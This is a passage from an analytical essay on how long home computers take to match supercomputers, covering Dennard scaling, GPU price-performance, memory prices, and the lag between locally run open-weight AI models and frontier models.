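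Part of this second slowdown probably comes from what the list leaves out. TOP500 (2026) counted just 27 new systems in November, the fewest ever "by a wide margin". The total speed of all 500 rose by about 4% in six months, to 19.57 exaFLOP/s. According to 翁, the organisers think growth has moved to "AI factories", the large data centres that companies build for AI and mostly do not submit to the list. 翁 also cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the AI computing capacity added worldwide each quarter is growing by a factor of 2.5 a year. If the largest of these data centres counted as supercomputers, *R* would be larger than the list indicates and still rising quickly.

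### The end of Dennard scaling

Until the mid-2000s, each new generation of chips had more transistors and ran them faster, without using more power. Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM explained in 1974 why this was possible, and engineers call the rule Dennard scaling.

The power a transistor uses when it switches is proportional to its capacitance (how much charge it holds per volt), the square of the voltage, and the clock speed. Suppose a manufacturer makes every dimension of the transistor 30% smaller and also lowers the voltage by 30%:

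- The area falls to 0.7 × 0.7, about half, so twice as many transistors fit on the chip.
- The capacitance falls to 0.7 of its old value, and the square of the voltage to about 0.5.
- Smaller transistors switch faster, so the clock speed can rise by a factor of 1.4.
- Each transistor uses 0.7 × 0.5 × 1.4, or about half as much power.

A chip with twice as many transistors, each using half the power, gives off the same heat as before. It can do up to 2.8 times as much arithmetic, because each transistor also switches 1.4 times as fast.

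The rule failed when manufacturers could no longer lower the voltage. At very low voltages a transistor does not switch off completely, so it leaks current even when idle. With the voltage fixed, the same shrink leaves the power of each transistor unchanged, so twice as many transistors at the higher clock speed produce twice the heat. The Next Platform (2019) dates the breakdown to between 2005 and 2007 and notes that processors have rarely run much above 3.5 gigahertz since.

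Manufacturers kept shrinking transistors but used the extra ones for more cores. Extra cores are less useful than a faster clock, which speeds up almost any program, even one that can use only a single core. Adding cores also let manufacturers choose how much of the progress to sell to households. Intel's mainstream desktop processors stayed at four cores from 2007 to 2017, while its server chips went from four to 28. Dongarra's laptops of those years probably had four cores too.

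In a 2019 talk reported by The Next Platform, Strohmaier blamed the end of Dennard scaling for the slower growth in speed on the TOP500 list. The last system on the list fell behind its old trend in June 2008, but the total speed of all 500 systems didn't fall behind until June 2013. Strohmaier attributed the five-year difference to budgets. Companies own most of the systems near the bottom, and when new machines offered less improvement for the money, they put off buying or bought smaller ones. Government laboratories own most of the systems at the top and have fairly stable annual budgets. When a new machine was not fast enough, they saved for another year or two and bought a bigger one. By 2013 they could not delay purchases any longer, partly because they also needed more memory, storage and network capacity.

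This explanation is plausible but does not fully fit the 2015 analysis. If speed per socket grew by a factor of 1.45 a year both before and after 2008, new processors were still improving as quickly as before, at least on Linpack. Most likely, companies saw less improvement in their own programs because Linpack keeps all the cores busy and many commercial programs do not. Electricity may also have put buyers off, since adding sockets raises the power bill as well as the purchase price.

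Strohmaier expected another slowdown when Moore's law itself ends, and thought it would affect the whole list immediately. The drop in No. 500's growth after 2019 looks like the slowdown he predicted, but the AI systems' absence from the list could produce the same pattern.

### Speed per dollar

If households always spent the same amount on a computer, *g* would equal the growth in speed per dollar. Researchers have estimated that growth many times, and Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* compares its own estimate with earlier ones. The economist William Nordhaus (2001) and the philosophers Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom (2008) studied ordinary processors (CPUs), while Asya Bergal (2019), of the research project AI Impacts, studied GPUs. Epoch AI collected prices and 32-bit peak speeds for 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 and fitted a straight line to the logarithm of speed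 per dollar.

| Estimate | Chips | Speed per dollar in | Doubling time (years) | Growth a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nordhaus | CPUs | instructions per second | 1.6 | 1.55 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | CPUs | instructions per second | 1.7 | 1.51 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | CPUs | FLOP/s | 2.3 | 1.35 |
| Bergal | GPUs | 32-bit FLOP/s | 4.4 | 1.17 |
| Bergal | GPUs | 16-bit FLOP/s | 3.0 | 1.26 |
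| Bergal | GPUs | 16-bit FLOP/s, fused operations | 1.8 | 1.46 |
| Epoch AI | all 470 GPUs | 32-bit FLOP/s | 2.46 | 1.33 |
| Epoch AI | best value each month | 32-bit FLOP/s | 2.95 | 1.26 |
| Epoch AI | 26 GPUs used in AI research | 32-bit FLOP/s | 2.07 | 1.40 |

AI Impacts also estimates that CPUs have had a tenfold gain every 7.7 years since 1940, the same rate that Sandberg and Bostrom estimated for FLOP/s. With LineShine's *R* of 5.2 million, the lag is 36 years at Nordhaus's rate and 99 years at Bergal's 32-bit rate.

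The estimates differ partly because they count different things. Nordhaus counted instructions, which include simple steps such as moving a number or comparing two of them. Sandberg and Bostrom measured both instructions and FLOP/s, and found that instructions per dollar grew faster than FLOP/s per dollar. Another reason is that the estimates cover different periods. Nordhaus's data end before Dennard scaling failed, and Epoch AI's begin at about the time it did.

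The number format probably makes less difference than Bergal's results suggest. In those results, the doubling time for 16-bit arithmetic falls from 3.0 years to 1.8 with *fused* operations, which do a multiplication and an addition in one step. But Epoch AI found a doubling time of 2.3 years for the 91 GPUs with 16-bit figures, not significantly different from its 32-bit result. Epoch suspects that Bergal's fused rate is unreliable because it rests on nine data points, each a GPU that set a new record for value. Epoch's larger dataset deserves more trust here, though it ends in 2021 and so misses recent chips with very fast 8-bit and 4-bit units.

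The choice of chips also affects the rate, but less than the table suggests. Epoch AI's 95% confidence interval for the doubling time of GPUs used in AI research runs from 1.54 to 3.13 years, which includes the 2.46 years for all GPUs. Epoch AI adds that laboratories may have started buying better GPUs, which would raise the rate without faster progress in the hardware.

More recent series mostly cover chips that households do not buy. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) includes only GPUs that developers used to train major AI models or that manufacturers designed for machine learning. Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* covers 24 AI chips and weights each by how much buyers spent on it. It finds that speed per dollar grew 49% a year after inflation between 2023 and 2025 (90% confidence interval 36% to 66%). Speed per dollar barely rose until mid-2024,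 then about doubled each year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. A rate based on one such switch is weak evidence for growth over the next few decades, especially in laptops.

For gaming cards, the best single estimate is that performance per dollar grows by a factor of 1.33 a year, based on the 470 GPUs. Even this may be too high for the most recent years. The Radeon HD 4850 of 2008 gave about 5 gigaFLOP/s per dollar in 32-bit arithmetic, and the RTX 5090, which launched at $1,999 in January 2025, gives about 53. This is growth of only 1.15 times a year before adjusting for inflation. The comparison understates the typical gain, because the HD 4850 was unusually good value and the RTX 5090 is the most expensive card in its range. But the newer card is 105 times as fast and costs ten times as much, so a good part of the gain in speed came from customers paying more. A lag measured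 to the best gaming card partly reflects how much enthusiasts are willing to spend, and a household with a fixed budget has to wait longer.

### The memory shortage of 2025 and 2026

The price of the same hardware can also rise. *Global Memory Shortage Crisis* (2025), by the market research firm IDC, describes a sharp rise in the price of DRAM, the main memory in PCs and phones, as demand from AI data centres outgrew supply. GPU servers need large amounts of DRAM, as well as high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which manufacturers make by stacking DRAM chips. In a June update, IDC (2026) adds that the main producers have deliberately limited how fast they expand, putting profit ahead of volume.

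In December 2025, IDC's moderate scenario for 2026 had PC prices rising by 4% to 6% and sales falling by 4.9%, while its pessimistic scenario had prices rising by up to 8% and sales falling by 8.9% (Tom's Hardware, *IDC expects average PC prices to jump by up to 8 percent*). In February, IDC (2026) forecast a larger fall in phone sales, of 12.9% in 2026, but a fall of only 0.5% in phone revenue, which implies that the average phone would cost about 14% more. Gizmochina (2025) reported that graphics cards would probably suffer too, but gave no figures. The RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes of memory, so its makers can hardly avoid the higher cost of memory.

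If PCs cost 8% more for the same speed, a buyer with a fixed budget has to wait ln(1.08) / ln(*g*) years for progress to make up the difference. That is about three months at *g* = 1.33 and under six months at 1.18. A 14% rise for phones means a wait of between five and ten months at the same growth rates. A single price rise of this size therefore adds little to a lag of 20 years or more.

Continued price rises would matter more, because they would reduce *g* itself. In February, IDC expected memory prices not to return to their 2025 level within its forecast period, and in June it expected shortages to last beyond 2027 in some parts of the market. The delay is also longer for jobs that need a lot of memory. Manufacturers can hold down the price of a PC by installing less memory, which leaves its FLOP/s almost unchanged but means that typical PCs take longer to match the CM-5's 32 gigabytes.

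## How techniques and chips moved between supercomputers and home computers

PCs became faster partly because their designers adopted techniques first developed for supercomputers. Two important ones, vector processing and out-of-order execution, took more than 20 years to reach PCs. Since about 1990, whole chip designs have also moved from PCs and game consoles into supercomputers, usually within two years.

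### Vector processing

A conventional processor of the 1970s needed a separate instruction for each addition, but a single instruction on the Cray-1 of 1976 could add two lists of up to 64 numbers. Each addition took six clock ticks, but the adder worked like an assembly line and accepted a new pair of numbers at every tick. It could therefore do 64 additions in about 70 ticks, instead of the 384 needed if each had to wait for the last to finish. The multiplier worked the same way and could pass its results straight to the adder, so the machine could do two FLOP per tick, or 160 megaFLOP/s at its peak, with 80 million ticks per second. Computers that processed lists of numbers this way, called vector machines, were at least ten times as fast as the conventional computers of their day, according to *Reinventing High Performance Computing* (Reed, Gannon and Dongarra, 2022).

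Intel first put instructions of this kind into a PC processor in January 1997, with the Pentium MMX. One instruction could add eight pairs of numbers, but only small whole numbers, such as the brightness of pixels. The Pentium III of 1999 handled four 32-bit floating-point numbers at a time, and the Pentium 4 of late 2000 handled two 64-bit ones. The Cray-1 used 64-bit numbers, so PCs adopted the general idea 21 years after it and could do the same kind of arithmetic more than 24 years after it.

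Applying the same calculation to a long list of numbers first had to become cheap. The Cray-1 had about 200,000 logic gates (circuits that each combine a few on-off signals) on more than 1,600 circuit boards. The Pentium MMX had 4.5 million transistors on one chip, enough for around a million gates, so the extra circuits cost Intel very little. Home users also needed a use for the technique. Video, digital sound and 3D games rely on it constantly, while word processors rarely do.

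PCs matched the Cray-1's speed before any of them had vector instructions. These instructions matter more now, since the widest of them tripled the speed of Longbottom's 2021 laptop on the Livermore loops.

### Out-of-order execution

A simple processor runs a program's instructions in the order they are listed. Suppose a program calculates *x* = *a*/*b*, then *y* = *x* + 1, then *z* = *c* × *d*. The division might take 30 clock cycles. The addition has to wait for *x*, but the multiplication doesn't, so a processor with out-of-order execution does the multiplication while the division is still running.

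IBM's System/360 Model 91, from 1967, could run floating-point instructions out of order. It had only four floating-point registers (storage slots inside the processor), so unrelated calculations often had to use the same one. The CDC 6600 could also reorder some instructions, but it had to pause when two of them wrote to the same register. Robert Tomasulo of IBM avoided these pauses by giving each pending result a tag. Later instructions waited for the tag instead of the register, which left the register free for other work.

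Intel's Pentium Pro brought out-of-order execution to PCs in November 1995, 28 years after IBM's System/360 Model 91. Most home users got it with the Pentium II in 1997.

Keeping track of instructions takes many transistors. The Model 91 could hold five floating-point operations in its waiting slots, while the Pentium Pro tracked up to 40 steps of a program at once. The Model 91 also could not always identify which instruction had caused a program to fail, because later ones might already have finished. In 1985 James Smith and Andrew Pleszkun described a solution, the reorder buffer, which holds back each result until all earlier instructions are complete. By the 1990s there was also more to gain from running instructions out of order, since processors had become much faster than memory and spent more of their time waiting for data.

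The 28-year delay probably had little effect on the lag. In Longbottom's tests, a 200 MHz Pentium Pro ran the Livermore loops 2.8 times as fast as a 100 MHz Pentium. The faster clock accounts for a factor of two, which leaves at most 1.4 for out-of-order execution and other improvements, such as a better cache. At the growth rate of the 1990s, a 1.4-fold increase in speed took about nine months.

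### The microprocessor takeover

Around 1990, some researchers argued that cheap microprocessors would displace the custom processors in supercomputers. Eugene Brooks of Lawrence Livermore called this the "attack of the killer micros". The argument depends on sales volume. Suppose a fast processor costs $100 million to design. A company that sells 1,000 of them to supercomputer centres has to recover $100,000 on each, but only $10 if it sells 10 million to PC owners. Even if the PC chip is slower, a laboratory can buy thousands and run them in parallel.

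Brooks's prediction came true within about 15 years. Reed and colleagues count 65 systems with Intel's i860 microprocessor on the first TOP500 list in 1993, and describe the rest as specialised designs. ASCI Red passed one teraFLOP/s in December 1996 with 7,264 Pentium Pros, 13 months after that chip went on sale for PCs. By 2004, clusters of standard computers made up most of the new systems on the list.

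Strohmaier and Meuer (2003), in *Supercomputing*, list the top ten supercomputers of November 2003. Nine used processors that manufacturers also sold in servers, workstations or PCs. The fastest, Japan's Earth Simulator, used custom vector processors.

A cluster that Virginia Tech had assembled from Apple Power Mac G5s, a desktop computer that had gone on sale only that summer, took third place. Its 2,200 processors, two in each Mac, reached 10.28 teraFLOP/s on Linpack, or 4.7 gigaFLOP/s each. The Earth Simulator's 5,120 custom processors reached 7.0 gigaFLOP/s each, only 1.5 times as fast as the Mac processors. The Macs cost about $5.2 million. Reed and colleagues put the cost of the Earth Simulator, which was 3.5 times as fast as the cluster, at about $500 million, including its building.

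The price comparison makes the Macs look better than they were. Each Earth Simulator processor could read memory about ten times as fast as a G5, which matters when solving sparse equations. The Macs' memory also could not correct errors, a serious fault in a machine with so many parts, and Virginia Tech replaced the Macs with Apple servers in 2004.

### From the PlayStation 3 to Roadrunner

Sony, Toshiba and IBM designed the Cell processor for the PlayStation 3, which went on sale in November 2006. Cell has one ordinary core and eight simpler vector units. Its peak speed in 64-bit arithmetic was only 15 gigaFLOP/s, so IBM redesigned the vector units for the Roadrunner supercomputer. *With Roadrunner's Retirement, Petascale Enters Middle Age* (Feldman, 2013) reports more than 100 gigaFLOP/s in 64-bit arithmetic for the improved chip, about seven times the original speed.

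Roadrunner had about 12,000 of these chips, with a combined peak of at least 1.2 petaFLOP/s. Its 6,000 dual-core x86 processors added only a few percent to that. Roadrunner became the first petaFLOP/s machine 19 months after the console's release, and it got nearly all its speed from a modified version of the console's chip.

The PlayStation never received the improvement. The improvement alone put Roadrunner's chip about five years ahead of the console in 64-bit arithmetic, if consumer speed grows by a factor of 1.45 a year. The chip's design had no successor. Feldman notes that programmers found the chip difficult, and that IBM cancelled the rumoured next version in 2009. Los Alamos shut Roadrunner down in 2013, when it was still the 22nd fastest computer in the world.

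### Gaming graphics chips

Vector processing returned to most large supercomputers through graphics chips developed for games. To draw a scene, a GPU applies the same steps to millions of pixels, so Nvidia's GPUs run each instruction on 32 sets of numbers, much as the Cray-1 ran a single instruction on a list of numbers.

Scientists who used GPUs for calculations at first had to write them as graphics operations. In 2006 Nvidia released CUDA, a system for programming its GPUs directly, and it later added faster 64-bit arithmetic and error-correcting memory to the chips. GPUs also do more arithmetic per watt than ordinary processors, which matters when electricity limits the size of a supercomputer.

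Titan, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, took first place on the TOP500 in November 2012 at 17.6 petaFLOP/s. It had 18,688 Nvidia GPUs, which supplied about 90% of its peak speed. Three months later Nvidia began selling the GeForce GTX Titan, a gaming card with the same chip design and nearly the same 64-bit speed as each of Titan's GPUs. If consumer chips become 1.45 times as fast each year, a single chip needs 26 years to match the combined speed of 18,688 of them.

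NVIDIA's *The Great Flip* reports that the share of the 100 fastest systems without accelerators fell from nearly 70% in 2019 to below 15%. Counts for the whole list in 2026 are lower:

| Share of TOP500 systems | June 2026 | November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intel processors | 53.2% | 50.4% |
| AMD processors | 38.4% | 39.8% |
| GPUs or other accelerators | 55.2% | 58.6% |

The June figures come from TOP500. For November, the processor shares come from ServerNews' *Самый скучный TOP500 за всю историю, но с небольшим китайским сюрпризом* (2026) and the accelerator share comes from Günsch's *445.000 im Durchschnitt*. Günsch counts 293 systems with accelerators and ServerNews counts 291, a negligible difference. Dongarra says 88% of the accelerated systems in June used Nvidia's chips.

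Systems with accelerators supply most of the list's speed. The Next Platform (2025) calculated that they had 86.2% of the list's total peak speed in November 2025. That share has probably fallen since, because LineShine, which has no accelerators, accounts for 11% of the list's total Linpack speed.

These parts are "commodity" in that any company can buy them, but few are consumer products. El Capitan's AMD chip, for example, has no gaming version.

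### Number of chips and speed per chip

A supercomputer's speed advantage over a home computer equals its number of processors multiplied by how much faster each one is than the home computer's processor. The table compares the 64-bit arithmetic speed of each supercomputer's processor with that of a consumer chip from about the same date. The CM-5's ratio uses measured speeds, and the last three ratios use peak speeds.

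| Machine | Processors | Consumer chip | Speed of one processor relative to it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CM-5, 1993 | 1,024 | Pentium, 66 MHz | 7 times |
| ASCI Red, 1997 | 7,264 | Pentium Pro | same chip |
| Virginia Tech, 2003 | 2,200 | Apple G5 | same chip |
| Roadrunner, 2008 | about 12,000 | PlayStation 3's Cell | 7 times |
| El Capitan, 2024 | 45,000 | Ryzen 9 9950X | 28 times |
| LineShine, 2026 | 45,360 | Ryzen 9 9950X | 27 times |

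The counts for El Capitan and LineShine follow from their total numbers of cores, at 252 and 304 per chip.

The Cray-1 had a single processor, so its lead came entirely from that processor's speed. In every machine in the table, the number of processors contributes more to the lead than the speed of each one. At a growth factor of 1.45 a year, the number of chips accounts for about 29 years of El Capitan's projected lag, and the speed of each chip accounts for nine. In 32-bit arithmetic, each El Capitan chip is only about 1.2 times as fast as an RTX 5090 gaming card, so almost the entire gap comes from the number of chips.

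Home computers can take decades to match a supercomputer even when both use the same chips. ASCI Red's peak speed was 7,264 times that of a PC with the same processor. Desktop processors took about 27 years to pass it, which implies that their peak speed grew by a factor of 1.39 a year. The Virginia Tech cluster's peak speed equaled that of 1,100 Power Macs. From the Power Mac to the Ryzen 9 9950X of 2024, desktop peak speed grew by a factor of about 1.27 a year. If that continues, a desktop processor will match the cluster around 2033, after 30 years.

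In *AMD And Nvidia Are Neck And Neck In HPC Supercomputing*, Morgan (2026) blames budgets more than technology for the slower growth of supercomputers. That fits the table, since a laboratory with more money could buy more chips.

### Chips that consumers cannot buy

Home computers and the largest supercomputers may no longer be converging. LineShine's processor, the LX2, isn't related to any consumer chip. Morgan reports that the Shenzhen centre designed it with Huawei as part of China's effort to make its own chips. Reed and colleagues had already observed that American export controls made China more determined to do so. LineShine performs 52 gigaFLOP/s per watt, close to the 55 of Frontier, which uses GPUs. So a design unrelated to gaming chips can now compete on energy efficiency as well as speed.

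Cloud companies, which design chips for their own data centres, are a larger exception. Dongarra's examples are Google's TPU, Amazon's Graviton4, Microsoft's Maia 200 and a processor from Alibaba. Reed and colleagues explain that these companies make money from services that run on their chips, whereas Intel, AMD and Nvidia sell chips. Price is another motive. The Next Platform's *Top500 Supers* (2024) describes Nvidia's GPUs and networks as too expensive for many buyers. 翁 cites an Epoch AI estimate that five American cloud companies controlled about 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, although much of that is still Nvidia hardware.

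Nvidia sold a gaming card with the Titan supercomputer's chip three months after Titan was installed. No one will do that with Google's TPUs, but the techniques can still spread. Google began using TPUs, which multiply matrices in hardware, in 2015, and Nvidia's gaming cards had tensor cores, which do the same job, by September 2018. That three-year gap is far shorter than the delays for vector processing and out-of-order execution, though Nvidia may not have taken the idea from Google.

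Google's chips are about as far ahead of gaming cards as Nvidia's data-centre chips are. Google's seventh-generation TPU does about 4,600 trillion 8-bit operations per second, Nvidia's B200 about 4,500 and the RTX 5090 about 840. If gaming cards get 33% faster each year, they will take six years to match one TPU. Google links thousands of TPUs in a single machine, and matching all of them would take around 30 years more.

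## Evidence from AI models run on home hardware

Epoch AI found that in August 2025, a gaming card costing less than $2,500 could run AI models about as capable as the best in the world had been 6 to 12 months earlier. That lag is far shorter than the 11 to 30 years that consumer chips took to match the speed of the record-holding supercomputers of the 1990s. Epoch AI's lag is based on what the machines can do, so a home computer catches up when its model scores as well as an older frontier model on the same tests, even if it does much less arithmetic.

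### Epoch AI's gaming-card study

Epoch AI first calculated the largest model that fits on the best gaming card of the time. A language model consists mostly of *parameters*, the numbers its developer adjusts during training. The card can run the model quickly only if all the parameters fit in the card's own memory. Epoch AI assumed users store the parameters in a 4-bit format, at about 0.54 bytes each. The model also needs about 7 gigabytes to keep track of a text of 8,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and other software takes about 2 gigabytes.

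On an RTX 4090, which has 24 gigabytes of memory, this leaves about 15 gigabytes for the parameters, enough for 27 billion. Epoch AI set its limits at 28 billion parameters for the RTX 4090 and 40 billion for the 32-gigabyte RTX 5090. These limits are generous for models that write out long chains of reasoning, because storing data about the text takes about 16 gigabytes at 20,000 tokens. That lowers the limit to about 25 billion parameters on the RTX 5090 and 11 billion on the RTX 4090, unless the user compresses that data too.

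The researchers then collected scores for the best open-weight models below these limits and for the best models of any kind. They fitted a straight line to each group's scores over time and calculated the average number of months between the two lines.

| Measure | What it tests | Average lag (months) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPQA Diamond | graduate-level science questions | 7.4 |
| MMLU-Pro | difficult multiple-choice questions in many subjects | 7.3 |
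| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | a combined score that includes both tests above | 6.3 |
| LM Arena | users' votes between two anonymous answers | 12.4 |

LG's EXAONE 4.0, with 32 billion parameters, scored 74% on GPQA Diamond in July 2025. OpenAI's o1 had scored 75% seven months earlier, in December 2024.

The three shorter lags are not independent evidence, because one comes from an index that includes the other two tests. Epoch AI warns that developers of small models are more likely to tune them to particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. The longer lag on LM Arena fits that warning, since users there ask their own questions and developers cannot prepare for a fixed list.

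However, the 12.4-month lag is an average over about two years, and the small models were catching up on LM Arena, gaining 125 points a year while the frontier gained 80. The highest-scoring small model in the data, Alibaba's Qwen3 30B of July 2025, had 1,382 points, a level that o1 had passed less than eight months earlier. By the end of the study, all four measures were therefore consistent with a lag of six to eight months.

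### A rough check for 2026

*Open-weight models*, Epoch AI's list of its work on the subject, includes no later study of gaming cards. But Epoch's general index of model ability, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), allows a rough check. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) explain the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*. They assume that each model has a single level of ability and each benchmark a single level of difficulty, much like the ratings of chess players and puzzles. They then find the values that best fit all the known scores, which lets them compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark.

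The data Epoch AI published in May 2026 include Qwen 3.5 Flash, the hosted version of an Alibaba model with 35 billion parameters, which is small enough to run on an RTX 5090. Qwen 3.5 Flash came out in February 2026 and scores 144.9, between Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet (142.0, February 2025) and OpenAI's o3 (147.3, April 2025). The lag was therefore 10 to 12 months, at the upper end of the range from 2025.

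This estimate relies on one model, and that model's score is uncertain. The confidence interval runs from 141 to 151, so the true lag could be as short as six or seven months or longer than a year. The score is also for the hosted version, and a copy with 4-bit parameters would do slightly worse. Still, there is no sign here that the lag had changed much since Epoch AI's study.

### Open-weight models of any size

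The more familiar estimates of the lag for open-weight models are shorter because they cover models of any size. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated an average lag of three months on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Its estimate for January to May 2026 was four months.

The four-month figure depends on a lenient definition of catching up. To allow for uncertainty in the scores, the researchers recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. An open-weight model counted as having caught up if it beat the older closed model in at least 5% of these recalculations. When they instead required its best-estimate score to exceed the closed model's, the lag rose to six months.

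*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses a different index and measures the lag in days. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights in November, and it grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears. For several other major models, the lag at release ranged from 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B to 175 days for Amazon Ergo.

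The lag is longer in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, had tested its predecessor, GLM-5.2, and found it four to seven months behind. GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from February 2026 on short tasks and one from November 2025 on longer simulated attacks.

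All of these estimates of the gap may be too short. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, probably because their developers tune them harder to the public ones. Companies also keep some of their best models to themselves, so the true frontier may be further ahead. According to the newsletter Interconnects, standard tests run models in a simple setup with a fixed budget of tokens, while programmers use them inside elaborate software that the models were trained with. The gap in everyday use could therefore be larger or smaller than on these tests.

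None of these lags applies to an ordinary home computer. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters, according to the talk *The Desktop Frontier* by Osman (2026), who runs a company that helps people run AI on their own machines. At 0.54 bytes each, the parameters take up about 400 gigabytes, more than the combined memory of twelve RTX 5090s. Osman suggests running the model on a server with eight professional graphics cards.

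Apple's expensive 512-gigabyte Mac Studio is a borderline case. It could hold GLM-5.2 and would run it at a usable speed, because the model uses only 40 billion of its parameters for each token. Reading those parameters from memory at about 800 gigabytes per second allows at most 37 tokens per second. The lag for an owner of that machine would be close to the open-weight figure, while having to fit the model on a gaming card adds roughly half a year for everyone else.

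### Why the lag is under a year

Better hardware explains little of the improvement in AI models run at home. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) tracks the best model that could run on Apple's most expensive laptop. Between May 2024 and May 2026, the best score on the Artificial Analysis index rose from 10 to 47, while the laptop's memory stayed at 128 gigabytes. Its memory bandwidth rose by about half, which made models faster but no more capable.

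The article describes this as a doubling every 10.7 months, more than twice as fast as Moore's law. That comparison means little, because a score of 20 on a set of tests does not indicate twice the ability of a score of 10. The article also makes progress look more sudden than it was. It names a model with a score of 14 as the best of March 2025 and attributes the later jump to 33 to a new design. But Alibaba's QwQ-32B was already available that month. In Epoch AI's data, it scores 48 on an older version of the same index, almost level with a small OpenAI model released in August. The overall rise is real, though, and happened with no extra memory.

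**Running a model takes far less computing than training it.** A model does about two FLOP per parameter for each token it generates, one multiplication and one addition. A model with 27 billion parameters needs about 54 gigaFLOP per token, or 54 teraFLOP for a 1,000-token answer. Epoch AI's rough estimate of the training compute for OpenAI's GPT-5 is 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, about the same as a trillion such answers. One gaming card would take thousands of years to do that training, but it can generate one of these answers in seconds.

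Memory bandwidth limits the speed, as it does for sparse equations. The card has to read all 15 gigabytes of the model's parameters for every token it generates. An RTX 5090 reads 1,790 gigabytes per second, so it can generate at most about 120 tokens per second. Its peak 32-bit arithmetic speed would allow about 1,900.

Home users don't have to pay for training. They need only a model's finished parameters, and companies such as Alibaba, Google and OpenAI have given some away. The lag therefore depends on business decisions as well as technology. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes how often companies change their minds. Meta argued for open models in 2024 but later moved towards closed ones, while the Chinese company Baidu moved towards open models after DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, released R1. If all companies stopped releasing parameters, home users would have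 only the models they already had, and the lag would grow by a month every month.

**Small models can learn from large ones.** In *distillation*, a developer has a large model answer many questions, often with its reasoning written out, and trains a small model on the results. DeepSeek did this with R1 and several smaller Qwen models. Epoch AI gives their scores on competition mathematics (AIME), a broader set of mathematics problems (MATH) and the science questions of GPQA:

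| Model | Total parameters (billions) | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, 32B | 32 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled, 14B | 14 | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled, 7B | 7 | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, 1.5B | 1.5 | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 32-billion-parameter distilled version of R1 needs about a twentieth of R1's memory and fits on an RTX 5090. It scores only seven points lower than R1 on AIME and three lower on MATH, but nine lower on GPQA, which depends more on knowledge. Below 14 billion parameters, AIME scores fall quickly. Epoch AI doubts that a distilled model could be a hundred times smaller than its teacher and keep the same broad range of abilities.

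**Users can compress the parameters.** Developers usually publish them as 16-bit numbers, at two bytes each, so a model with 27 billion parameters takes up 54 gigabytes and does not fit on any gaming card. Rounding each parameter to the nearest of 16 levels reduces it to 4 bits, or half a byte, and the scaling factors shared by small groups of parameters add 0.04 bytes each. The model shrinks to 15 gigabytes and, according to *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop*, typically loses one to three points on the index. One compressed version of DeepSeek V4 Flash fits 284 billion parameters into 81 gigabytes, an average of 2.3 bits each, by keeping the most sensitive ones at 8 bits and rounding most of the rest to about two.

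DeepSeek V4 Flash is also a *mixture of experts*, a model that uses only some of its parameters for each token, in this case 13 billion. This design suits laptops with a lot of fairly slow memory, because the laptop has to store all the parameters but reads only a fraction of them for each token. It helps much less on a gaming card, which has fast memory but too little to hold all the parameters.

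### How fast the requirements are falling

Better methods can shorten the lag considerably. Suppose a job needs 1,000 times as much computing as a home computer can provide. If only hardware improves, and gaming cards' performance per dollar grows 33% a year, the lag formula gives a wait of 24 years. If better methods also cut the computing needed to a third of the previous year's level each year, combined progress is fourfold a year and the wait is five years. If they cut it to a sixth each year, the wait is just over three years.

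Both rates come from recent research. Ho and colleagues estimate that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, used benchmark results and archived prices from April 2024 to late 2025 to estimate how quickly the price of running a model with a given score fell. Among the models with the best scores for their price, it fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year.

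Some of that fall comes from cheaper hardware, and some from companies cutting their profit margins. To remove the effect of margins, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open-weight models, which any company can host, so competition should keep their prices close to cost. After they also adjusted for falling hardware prices, the remaining fall was a factor of about 3 a year, which they attribute to better algorithms.

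Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI had earlier found much faster declines, with prices falling by a factor of between 10 and 1,000 a year, depending on the level of performance. The estimates differ mainly because Cottier's group measured the price per token, and newer models often write many more tokens to solve a problem. If the price per token falls tenfold but a model writes five times as many tokens, the price of the answer only halves. Gundlach and colleagues counted the tokens each model used on each benchmark, which is a better measure of what a user pays. They also had almost ten times as many models per benchmark, and their data start later, so they miss any early price collapse.

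The two studies agree that the rate depends heavily on the level of performance. In Gundlach and colleagues' data, the price of reaching the highest range of GPQA scores fell by a factor of 31 a year, while the price of reaching the lowest range fell by a factor of only 1.7. Costs seem to fall fastest soon after a capability first appears, when home users are still waiting for it, so a single average rate is a poor guide to the lag.

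For home users, the number of parameters matters more than the price. Osman cites a study of 51 open-weight models, which found that the number needed for a given performance halves about every three and a half months, or falls by a factor of 11 a year. At that rate, the number needed to match GLM-5.2 would fall from 744 billion to the 40 billion that an RTX 5090 can run in 15 months. Osman predicts about 18 months, or late 2027, and calls that conservative. If the number fell by a factor of only 3 a year, the same reduction would take almost three years.

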